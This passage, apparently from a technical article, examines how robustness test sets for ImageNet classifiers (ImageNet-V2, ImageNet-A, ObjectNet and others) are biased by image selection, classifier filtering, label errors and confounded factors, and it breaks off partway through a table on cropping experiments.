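# Flaws in robustness test sets for image classifiers, and controlled synthetic benchmarks as a remedy

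## Image classifiers, distribution shift and the main test sets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to connect pictures with labels from a large collection of labelled examples. A classifier's robustness is its ability to keep labelling correctly when the pictures differ from those examples. Researchers usually measure it by running the classifier on a second set of pictures, gathered or altered to be different, and recording how far its accuracy falls. These test sets have flaws in how their pictures are selected and labelled, and most change many properties of a picture at once, which makes a fall in accuracy much easier to measure than to explain. One remedy is to use controlled synthetic benchmarks, which are sets of composed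 or rendered pictures in which the experimenter varies one property, such as the size of the object, and keeps everything else the same.

### From photograph to score

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled images from the web. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) warns that the name can refer to either the full collection or a subset of it. The full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The subset, ImageNet-1K, is the one on which researchers normally report scores. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so published scores come from the validation images, and "ImageNet accuracy" without further qualification nearly always means accuracy on those 50,000 images.

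For each picture an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that highest-scoring class is the labelled one. (Some papers also give top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the labelled class is anywhere among the five highest.)

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to prepare test images. The tester resizes each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, keeping the proportions, and then crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to about 341 by 256, and the crop keeps only about 57% of that area, so an object near the left or right edge may be partly or completely cut off. Training usually uses random crops of many sizes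 and shapes instead. Objects therefore tend to have different apparent sizes in training and in testing, even when the test is not meant to measure robustness.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. Let X be an image and Y its correct label. The training data come from a distribution P_train(X, Y), which gives the probability of each image-label pair, and the test data come from P_test(X, Y). A shift occurs when these two distributions differ.

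Training and test data can differ in several ways, and the most important here is covariate shift, in which P(X), the mix of pictures, changes but P(Y|X), the probability of a label given a picture, stays the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* that people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. A classifier can do well on such photographs by relying on the water, but it would then tend to mislabel tortoises in the sea. Testing it on many pictures of tortoises in the sea would be a covariate shift, because these pictures were rare in training but their correct label is still "tortoise".

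The usual robustness score is P_test(Y = f(X)), the probability that the class f(X) returned by the classifier matches the label Y for a picture X from the test distribution. This is ordinary top-1 accuracy, computed on shifted data. In practice, the score is estimated from a finite sample, so it has a sampling error that depends on the number of images. For a test set of 10,000 images, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the 95% confidence interval at no more than one percentage point either way.

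An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is designed to differ from the training data while keeping the same classes. A handful of these sets have become standard for ImageNet classifiers.

### The standard test sets

ImageNet-V2 comes from the same paper by Recht and colleagues, who tried harder to avoid a shift than the makers of any of the other sets. They followed the procedure used to collect ImageNet's validation images as closely as they could, searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and having workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, pick out the ones that showed the right class. They wanted to know whether accuracy on the original images carries over to new ones from the same source, or whether nearly ten years of tuning against one validation set had inflated the scores. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a widely used convolutional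 network, fell from 78.3% on the original images to 67.0% on the new ones.

ImageNet-C instead damages existing pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images, each at five levels of severity. Most imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, frost when ice crystals form on the lens, and pixelation when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. The set is meant to measure average performance under common damage, not the worst case an attacker could construct. Its score is called the mean corruption error. For each kind of corruption, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the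 2012 ImageNet competition. The score is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better; the 50-layer ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from unmodified photographs that a classifier got wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be egregious (a Persian cat labelled as a candle, not one terrier labelled as another) and downloaded pictures from Flickr, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each picture. The team discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, so that no single type of error would dominate, and picked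 clear pictures of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, then 1,452 and finally 80. The aim was to measure performance without the easy pictures, including those in which the background alone reveals the class. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, scored about 2%, while the team estimated that humans would score about 90%.

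Two test sets use renditions of objects instead of ordinary photographs. Annotators of the original ImageNet were told to accept only photos, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), deliberately did the reverse with ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), which includes cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students checked the images, which came mainly from Flickr. The set tests whether models can still recognise objects when the textures of real objects are missing. ResNet-50 scored 36.1% on it, compared with 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang and colleagues, covers a narrower range of styles but includes all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited the results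 to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. Where a class ended up with fewer than 50 sketches, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number. They wanted to test whether a model can extrapolate to pictures without colour or photographic texture. AlexNet labelled 12% of the sketches correctly.

ObjectNet is a test set of photographs of real objects. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that its makers crowd-sourced the pictures and controlled the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. Djolonga and colleagues describe the images as showing objects in unusual poses in cluttered, natural scenes. ObjectNet tests whether classifiers can recognize objects outside their usual settings and from unusual angles.

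The last two sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, come from video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, drew one frame at random, the anchor, from each of several thousand clips, and took up to ten frames before it and ten after it. Four expert annotators compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor and removed the pairs that differed visibly, for instance because of fast motion or a change of background. The frames left in each group look almost the same to a person. The pm-k score counts a group as correct only if the classifier correctly labels the anchor and every remaining frame within k steps of it. With k at 10, about a third of a second of video in each direction, a ResNet-50 scored 52.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, compared with 67.5% on the anchors alone.

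For ObjectNet and the video sets, the table counts only the ImageNet classes they cover, using figures from Djolonga and colleagues.

| Test set | Source of the images | Size | Classes | Intended test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New Flickr photographs, original recipe | 10,000 | 1,000 | Whether accuracy carries over to fresh images of the same kind |
| ImageNet-C | Validation images with computed damage | 50,000 images × 15 corruptions × 5 severities | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts |
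| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 | Hard but unmodified photographs |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys, sculptures and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 | Recognition without natural texture |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches from Google Images | 50,000 | 1,000 | Recognition without colour or photographic texture |
| ObjectNet | Photographs that crowd workers took to order | 18,574 in the shared classes | 113 | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
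| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Neighbouring video frames | 1,109 anchors, 21,070 neighbours | 293 | Stability under tiny natural changes |
| YTBB-Robust | Neighbouring YouTube frames | 2,030 anchors, 36,827 neighbours | 229 | The same |

Most of these sets date from 2019, and all of them are still in use. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes nearly all of them in a benchmark for methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled shifted data. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) examines what a small vision transformer (a newer type of network than the convolutional ones above) gains from copying another's attention patterns. It measures robustness by accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, with ImageNet-C as a secondary check. Conclusions about new training methods still depend on how researchers interpret scores on these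 sets.

### Factors of variation and photographers' habits

A factor of variation is a property of an image that can change without changing the correct label. For example, the correct label for a photo of a dog is still "dog" if the photo is darker, the background is carpet instead of lawn, or the dog is in a corner of the frame.

Image-level factors, such as noise, blur, brightness and compression, affect the whole picture, so a short program can apply them to any photograph without identifying what is in it, as in ImageNet-C. Object-level factors, such as an object's size, position and rotation in the scene and how much of it is hidden, are much harder to change in an existing photograph, because that requires knowing which pixels belong to the object and what lies behind it. ImageNet-C accordingly has no occlusions, translations or rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common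 Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Its companion set ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built to measure how stable a prediction is, does include sequences that slide, rotate, tilt or rescale the image, but these move the entire picture, background included. They don't test, for example, whether a classifier can recognise an overturned chair in an upright room.

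Object-level changes are nonetheless routine when classifiers are in use. Hendrycks and colleagues note in the ImageNet-R paper that object size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom all shift with the day-to-day operation of a camera. A security camera or a robot takes pictures without first moving close to an object and centring it.

A collection of photographs reflects what people choose to photograph and how they like to frame it, which is often called photographer's bias. Someone who wants a picture of a dog points the camera at the dog and steps closer until it fills a good part of the frame. If the dog comes out as a speck near the edge, the photographer takes another picture, or keeps this one and tags it "beach". A search for "dog" will then probably miss it, and an annotator choosing clear pictures of dogs has little reason to pick it. Each step removes small and off-centre objects. The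 literature offers some support for the bias in size. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the ImageNet-A paper, relay the observation that ImageNet's test images tend to be "simple, clear, close-up images". The same reasoning suggests centre bias, the tendency of objects in a dataset to lie near the middle of the image, although this is inferred from how people use cameras rather than measured. The central crop adds to this bias by cutting away the margins, where off-centre objects would be.

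Rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. Suppose that one validation image in fifty shows its object small and close to an edge. A classifier that failed on every such image could still score 98%. Its accuracy would drop sharply on a new test set with many more of these images, and the score would not show that object size and position were responsible.

### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

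ImageNet-V2 shows how far one can get with accuracy figures alone. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into three parts, where L is the error rate and D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last bracket is sampling error, which is about one point, far too small to explain a drop of eleven. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test images. If that were the cause, later models should have lost more accuracy, because they had more opportunity for such tuning, but they lost less, and the ranking of the models barely changed. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, which the team had done its best to make the same.

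This careful elimination still leaves a single number for everything that differs between two collections of photographs. The objects in the new one might be smaller, further from the centre, in front of busier backgrounds, or harder to name. The other test sets deliberately change more. In their overview, Yu and colleagues label each test set by its type of shift: "style" for ImageNet-R, "camera location" for ObjectNet, and "data collection" for ImageNet-V2. These labels describe where the pictures came from rather than a property of the pictures that a classifier might fail on. Hendrycks and colleagues complained in 2020 that existing robustness sets vary several factors simultaneously and in unspecified ways, which made it hard to decide between competing explanations of the results. Anyone who has to act on a robustness score, by collecting different training data or moving a camera,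 needs to know what caused the fall in accuracy.

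## Checking how the test images were selected and labelled

To build a test set, someone gathers candidate images, and then people or programs discard most of them. The selection rule can change measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points even when every remaining image is a correctly labelled photograph, so an audit should begin with that rule. ImageNet-V2 is a good first case because two research groups have measured its selection in detail.

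### Selection frequency in ImageNet-V2

The Mechanical Turk workers who screened pictures for ImageNet-V2 saw grids of 48 images under the definition of one class and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. If 8 of 10 accept a picture as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.8. A low value can mean that the label is wrong or only that the picture is confusing, so the measure is a rough gauge of how easily people recognise the class.

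Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into the grids so that the same workers judged old and new images together. For each class, they estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images and drew ten new images to match it. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the finished set and 0.71 for the original images. The new set was slightly easier by this measure, but average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower.

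The team also used stricter rules to draw two other sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in average top-1 accuracy from the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original spread (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
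| Highest frequencies in the class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. The original validation images had a measured frequency of only 0.71, although accuracy alone would suggest that they belong between the sets at 0.85 and 0.93.

### How noise biases a matched set

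Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop to the small number of annotators. Each image has a true selection frequency s, the rate at which the whole population of annotators would accept it. Ten annotators give an unbiased estimate of s, since it would average out to s over many repetitions. Using that estimate to select images introduces bias.

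Suppose, as an invented example, that every image has a true frequency of either 0.5 or 0.9. About 4.4% of the 0.5 images and 19.4% of the 0.9 images would be accepted by exactly 8 of 10 annotators. In a pool of 300 0.5 images and 100 0.9 images, that is about 13 and 19 images respectively, with an average true frequency of about 0.74. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 4 and 58 images, with an average of about 0.87. Both groups have an observed score of 0.8, but people would, on average, recognise the images in the second group more readily.

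The two sources behind ImageNet-V2 differed in this way. The original validation images had already been screened once when ImageNet was built, while the Flickr candidates were raw search results and probably included many more poor pictures. A Flickr picture that 8 of 10 workers accepted was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score.

More annotators shrink the problem. If 32 of 40 accept an image in the invented example, the average true frequency is about 0.90 for both pools. Engstrom and colleagues worked out a simple model of how fast this happens. They described the Flickr frequencies by a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and the ImageNet frequencies by one with parameters α + 1 and β, which leans further towards 1. With n annotators per image, matching on the observed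 scores then produces a mixture:

p_V2(s) = n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

When α and β are both 2, ten annotators produce a set whose frequencies are 71% like ImageNet's and 29% like the unfiltered Flickr pool's. Forty annotators reduce the Flickr share to 9%, but no finite number of annotators removes it entirely.

The 0.73 average could not have shown any of this, because it was calculated from the same readings used to select the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those ten flips cannot distinguish the chosen coins from two-headed ones, so new flips are needed to tell them apart.

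### Measuring the frequencies again

So they collected new judgements. Forty annotators saw each image, in grids that mixed ten original validation images, ten from ImageNet-V2, 22 other Flickr pictures and six controls from other classes. The annotators were not told which source a picture came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new set's earlier small advantage became a deficit of 4.5 points.

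Both averages were well above the old ones, probably because the new study paid more and admitted only workers with a good approval record. One could therefore object that the deficit came from the new set-up. To answer this objection, Engstrom and colleagues went back to the raw judgements from the original study. When they repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the noise explanation predicts. They also matched images using five judgements, checked the result against judgements they had held back, and found that the judgements used for matching overstated the true frequency by two to three points.

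The next step was to convert the difference in frequency into a difference in accuracy. Let V1 be the original set and V2* a version of ImageNet-V2 reweighted so that its true selection frequencies match those of V1. Leaving out sampling error, which the team judged negligible, the gap splits into two parts:

A(V1) − A(V2) = [A(V1) − A(V2*)] + [A(V2*) − A(V2)]

A is a classifier's accuracy. The last bracket is the loss due to selection frequency, and the bracket before it is everything else. The accuracy on V2* is

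A(V2*) = ∫ g(s) p₁(s) ds

where g(s) is accuracy on ImageNet-V2 images with true frequency s, and p₁(s) is how common that frequency is in the original set. Neither function is directly observable, so the team estimated the integral in three ways.

Treating the 40-annotator readings as the true frequencies left 5.7 points of the gap unexplained. This figure is still too high, because 40 readings are also noisy. A jackknife correction, which estimates the remaining bias by recomputing the result with one annotator left out at a time, lowered it to 4.6. The final estimate came from fitting smooth curves for the true frequencies and for g(s), using a model that includes the randomness of the readings. On this estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop, and 3.6 ± 1.5 points remain unexplained.

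The last figure depends on the fitted curves having roughly the right shape, although it changed little when the team varied the curves' flexibility. The remainder is probably too large because the model omits two things. It does not account for some annotators accepting pictures more readily than others. It also does not account for the original images having passed two screenings, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones passed only the later one.

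The correction also weakens the case against tuning as the cause of the accuracy drop. That case rested on better models losing less accuracy. In the reanalysis, each point gained on the original set came with a gain of 1.13 ± 0.05 points on ImageNet-V2 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it, so better models no longer clearly lose less, though there is still no sign that they lose more.

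Classifiers' accuracy is indeed about 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2. But most of the loss comes from pictures that people also find less convincing, so the full drop shouldn't be attributed to moving to new pictures of equal difficulty.

### Test sets filtered by a classifier

The main filter for ImageNet-A kept only images that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong, and this changes what every score on the set means. The ordinary accuracy of a classifier f is P(f right). On images that a classifier g got wrong, f's accuracy is P(f right | g wrong), which depends on how many mistakes f and g share.

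Suppose that the filter model mislabels 20 of 100 pictures, and that the filtered set keeps only those 20. Two other models also mislabel 20 of the 100 each, so they are equally accurate on the full set. If one shares 15 of its mistakes with the filter model and the other shares only 10, they will score 25% and 50% on the filtered set. The filter model will score zero on it, however accurate it is on the full set.

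In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested six well-known classifiers on several of the standard sets and on a new set of their own. Four of the classifiers are convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets), and a fifth, ViT-B/32, is a vision transformer. The sixth, CLIP ViT-L/14, is an OpenAI model trained on images and text from the internet.

| Top-1 accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A (filtered with ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (filtered with CLIP ViT-L/14) |
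|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 14.23 | 1.75 | 7.34 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 28.32 | 2.69 | 12.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45 | 27.59 | 1.37 | 10.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 36.18 | 0.21 | 14.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 30.89 | 9.64 | 18.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 66.32 | 71.28 | 1.86 |

ResNet-50 is the best of the four convolutional networks on ImageNet and ObjectNet, but on ImageNet-A it comes last, behind AlexNet. ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design, is second to last on ImageNet-A. ViT-B/32, a transformer, matches ResNet-50 on ImageNet and trails it on ObjectNet, but scores far higher on ImageNet-A. Some of that lead may reflect better recognition of difficult pictures. Some of it must come from the filter, which removed every picture that ResNet-50 could label and kept the ones that only ViT-B/32 could. The scores alone do not show how much of the lead comes from the filter.

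The defence of ImageNet-A is that its makers wanted to expose failures. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the pictures as real-world examples that fool current classifiers, and reports that those that fool ResNet-50 also reliably fool models that played no part in the filtering. Finding thousands of clear photographs that many classifiers get wrong is a real result, and it doesn't require a representative sample. Hendrycks and colleagues even had to look beyond ImageNet for their pictures, because its test set was so small that filtering would have left some classes empty. The defence holds for the claim that such failures exist and that different models share them. It does not cover reading a score of 2% as the rate at which a classifier would succeed on photographs in general, or ranking models that resemble the filter model against models that do not. (ImageNet-A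 also has a strong centre bias, a separate problem.)

Taesiri and colleagues later made the same choice with a newer model. They wanted images that stay difficult however well the object is framed, so they took images from ImageNet and six of its derived sets and cropped each one in 324 ways, at 36 sizes and nine positions. They included an image in ImageNet-Hard only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every crop. CLIP is by far the best of the six models on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but the worst on ImageNet-Hard. The penalty was heaviest for its closest relative, a higher-resolution model from OpenAI, which scored 2.02%. The 68 models from OpenCLIP, an independent open-source version, all scored below 16%, while EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, reached 39%.

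Filtering by failure also concentrates labelling mistakes. When a strong classifier disagrees with a label in all 324 crops, the label may be wrong. One team member flagged 3,133 of the 13,630 candidate images as doubtful, and after a review by 41 students the team removed 2,280 of those flagged. They removed another 370 whose classes overlap, as "tub" and "bathtub" do. They still estimate that 14.7% of the final 10,980 images have faulty labels.

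### Wrong labels and where they spread

Many of these mistakes go back to ImageNet itself. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), several classifiers proposed labels for each validation image and people judged the proposals. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who labelled every prominent object that belongs to an ImageNet class. They found several valid labels in 33.3% of the images and an incorrect original label in about 12%. Of the mislabelled images, 2,763 show a single different class, 1,387 show several classes but not the labelled one, and 1,886 show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

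Some sources give a different number, 2,597, for the images that this re-annotation assigned to no class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, explain that this number combines 474 images marked as showing no ImageNet class with 2,123 marked "uncertain". They reviewed all of them using reverse image search and model-written descriptions. Only 655 clearly lay outside the 1,000 classes, including an image of a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did show a valid class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The review found a valid class even in 197 of the 474 images that the annotators had firmly rejected, which shows that careful re-annotation also produces errors.

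Wrong labels distort comparisons between kinds of model more than they distort the scores of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Volkov and colleagues rescored models using the new labels, which accept any valid class. EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also handles images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. A likely reason is that classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned patterns in how its images were labelled, along with its classes.

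ImageNet-C reuses ImageNet's validation images and inherits their faulty labels. So does the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet and ImageNet-C, except where its makers corrected or removed them. ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet use new pictures and take only their class definitions from ImageNet, including the overlapping ones, but they have labelling errors of their own. To estimate these, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which the models GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed and counted how often the label differed from their answer. They then subtracted the rate at which the two models agree on a wrong answer for ImageNet. This gave minimum error rates of about 4.4% for ImageNet-V2, 5.8% for ImageNet-A, 1.5% for ImageNet-R, 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch and 2.3% for ObjectNet. The method assumes that the models are no more likely to share a mistake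 on these sets than on ImageNet. This assumption is unlikely to hold for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because they mislead classifiers, so its 5.8% may be too high.

### Questions for an audit

The auditor should find out who or what filtered the images. If a classifier did, the auditor should leave that model and closely related models out of any ranking, and check whether the remaining models rank in the same order on a set that no classifier filtered. The auditor should also find out how the labels were chosen. Annotators in both relabelling projects worked with suggestions from models, which can steer them towards the answers that models tend to give.

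The choice of measure matters because a filter can change the mix of pictures in ways nobody intended. Recht and colleagues suspected that the images workers selected less often might have smaller objects, unusual poses or effects such as sepia, but they did not test this. If they were right, matching on selection frequency also partly matched on object size, and any error in the matching changed the object sizes as well.

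Selection frequency is noisier when fewer annotators judge each image. An image that only half of all annotators would accept still has a 17% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. With 40 annotators, its chance of reaching the same 70% mark is below 1%. Where the individual votes are available, the auditor can repeat the selection using half of the annotators, then compute the selection frequency of the chosen images from the other half. If the frequency is clearly lower in the second half, the published figure is too high.

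## Checking which factors change together

A test set with sound labels and a fair selection rule can still mislead, because the properties of photographs tend to change together. For example, a photo taken from across a room shows a smaller object and more of the furniture around it, so small objects tend to appear with cluttered backgrounds. When two factors change together like this, they are confounded, and we can't separate their effects by looking at accuracy alone.

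### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier's accuracy depends only on the size of the object and the background behind it.

| | Plain background | Cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| Large object | 90% | 60% |
| Small object | 80% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of large objects on plain backgrounds. Shrinking the object lowers accuracy by 10 points on either background, and adding clutter lowers it by 30 points at either size. A test set has 1,000 large objects, 800 of them on plain backgrounds and 200 on cluttered ones, and 1,000 small objects with those proportions reversed. The classifier gets 720 + 120 = 840 of the large objects right and 160 + 400 = 560 of the small ones. Comparing the images by size alone therefore gives accuracies of 84% and 56%. Size accounts for only 10 points of that 28-point gap, and the other 18 arise because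 the small objects are more often on cluttered backgrounds.

The other 18 points come from the backgrounds. Plain backgrounds make up 80% of the pictures of large objects and 20% of the pictures of small ones, and a plain background is worth 30 points:

observed gap = effect of size + (0.8 − 0.2) × effect of background = 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28

Confounding can also hide an effect or reverse it. If 80% of the small objects were on plain backgrounds and 80% of the large ones on cluttered backgrounds, the classifier would score 66% on large objects and 74% on small ones, so small objects would look easier to classify. Collecting more pictures in the same proportions would not help in either case, because it would only make the same biased estimates more precise.

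If somebody has recorded the background of every picture, comparing large and small objects on the same background gives the correct difference of 10 points. This comparison is less precise, because only 200 large objects appear on cluttered backgrounds. The 95% margin of error there is about 8 points either way. If no large objects appeared on cluttered backgrounds, the test set could not be used to separate the effects of size and background. The comparison also corrects only for factors that somebody recorded.

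### ObjectNet's instructions to photographers

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to break such links when they collected the pictures for *ObjectNet*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph things in their own homes according to random instructions. Each instruction named one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker picked an object from a short list of things they might own. An animation on their phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The box stayed on the camera screen so that the worker could line up the object with it. Workers saw no example photographs, because these might have steered them towards objects that looked a certain way. They matched the requested rotation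 to within about 20 degrees.

ObjectNet assigned rooms at random, so a teapot was about as likely to appear in a bedroom as in a kitchen. A classifier that has learned to associate teapots with kitchens therefore gains little from that association on this test set.

The team tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018, and all of them scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the 113 classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152 labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. These figures are out of date as a measure of what classifiers can do, since CLIP ViT-L/14 had reached 66% by 2023, but how to explain such a drop is still an open problem.

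Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop of 40 to 45 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet to their controls for rotation, room and viewpoint. But the random instructions separate these factors only within ObjectNet, and images were not randomly assigned to the two datasets. ObjectNet's pictures were taken with phones in private homes and show movable, medium-sized household objects. The team gave no instructions about where in the room to put the object or how much clutter to leave around it. All of these factors changed along with rotation, room and viewpoint, so the drop reflects their combined effect.

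In ObjectNet, too, some factors still vary with object class. Workers can rotate a mug more easily than a bench, so rotation depends partly on class, and they held some kinds of object more often than others. The team also discarded about 48% of the 95,824 pictures they received. Many workers had photographed a screen (23% of the pictures) or worked from shared premises where the same backgrounds recurred (20%), and others had used the wrong room. Workers may have failed more often at awkward combinations, so the remaining pictures may not follow the random plan exactly.

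### What the breakdown by factor can support

To find out what each control contributed, the team broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by setting. They reported gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. But they ranked the settings separately within each class and then averaged the ranked values, so the "best room" can be the kitchen for one class and the bedroom for another.

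This procedure produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. The shared classes average about 164 pictures each, or 41 per room. If a classifier's true accuracy on such a class were 30% in all four rooms, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst. With three viewpoints, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. The chance gap is smaller for classes that the classifier nearly always gets right or wrong, so its average over all classes is probably somewhat lower. It is still large enough that the reported 15-point gap does not show that the room affects accuracy.

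Two other calculations avoid the problem. A tester can average the accuracy in each named room over all classes and then compare the rooms, but this would miss a room that raises accuracy for some classes and lowers it for others. To catch such effects, the tester can use half of the pictures to pick the best and worst room for each class, then measure the accuracy gap between those rooms on the other half.

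The same objection applies to the team's observation that keeping only the better-performing settings mostly restores accuracy to ImageNet's level. Choosing settings by their results raises accuracy whether or not the settings matter.

The team also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on a few ObjectNet pictures, which the dataset's licence otherwise forbids. With eight pictures per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. An earlier survey that the team cites found that eight pictures per class added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. The team concluded that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, not because of some quirk of its pictures that a network could quickly learn. Clutter could explain the result equally well, because a network that fails when a picture shows several objects will not necessarily learn from eight pictures per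 class which object to name.

### Cropping to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, tested the clutter explanation. He argued that ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures show scenes, so the drop might occur because a classifier has to find the object as well as name it. In all 18,574 pictures in the shared classes, he drew a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object. He ran six networks on the whole pictures and on the contents of the boxes.

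Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Compared with the whole-picture scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, the gain was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji's own whole-picture scores were lower than theirs. He suspected that they had averaged over several altered copies of each picture at test time, which he did not do, but he could not check because their code was not available. The gain of 20 to 30 points is the like-for-like comparison, since both sets of scores are Borji's own. The gap between his whole-picture scores and the published ones also shows that processing details can change an ObjectNet score by about ten points on the same pictures.

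Djolonga and colleagues also concluded from an early version of this analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), that a picture containing several objects may not have a well-defined correct label. In that case, the difference from ImageNet goes beyond a covariate shift.

But cropping to the box also changes several factors at once. It removes other objects and most of the background, moves the object to the centre and enlarges it to fill the network's input. The gain of 20 to 30 points is the combined effect of these changes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

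A segmentation mask is more precise than a box because it marks exactly which pixels belong to the object. Borji had no masks for ObjectNet, so he used 1,000 pictures from ten classes of MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. On average, the object filled about 19% of the picture. He trained one ResNet-18 on whole pictures, one on the boxed regions and one on masked objects against a dark background. He tested each on the kind of picture it was trained on, which removes the mismatch between training on single objects and testing on scenes.

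| What the network saw (MS COCO, ten classes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 66.9% |
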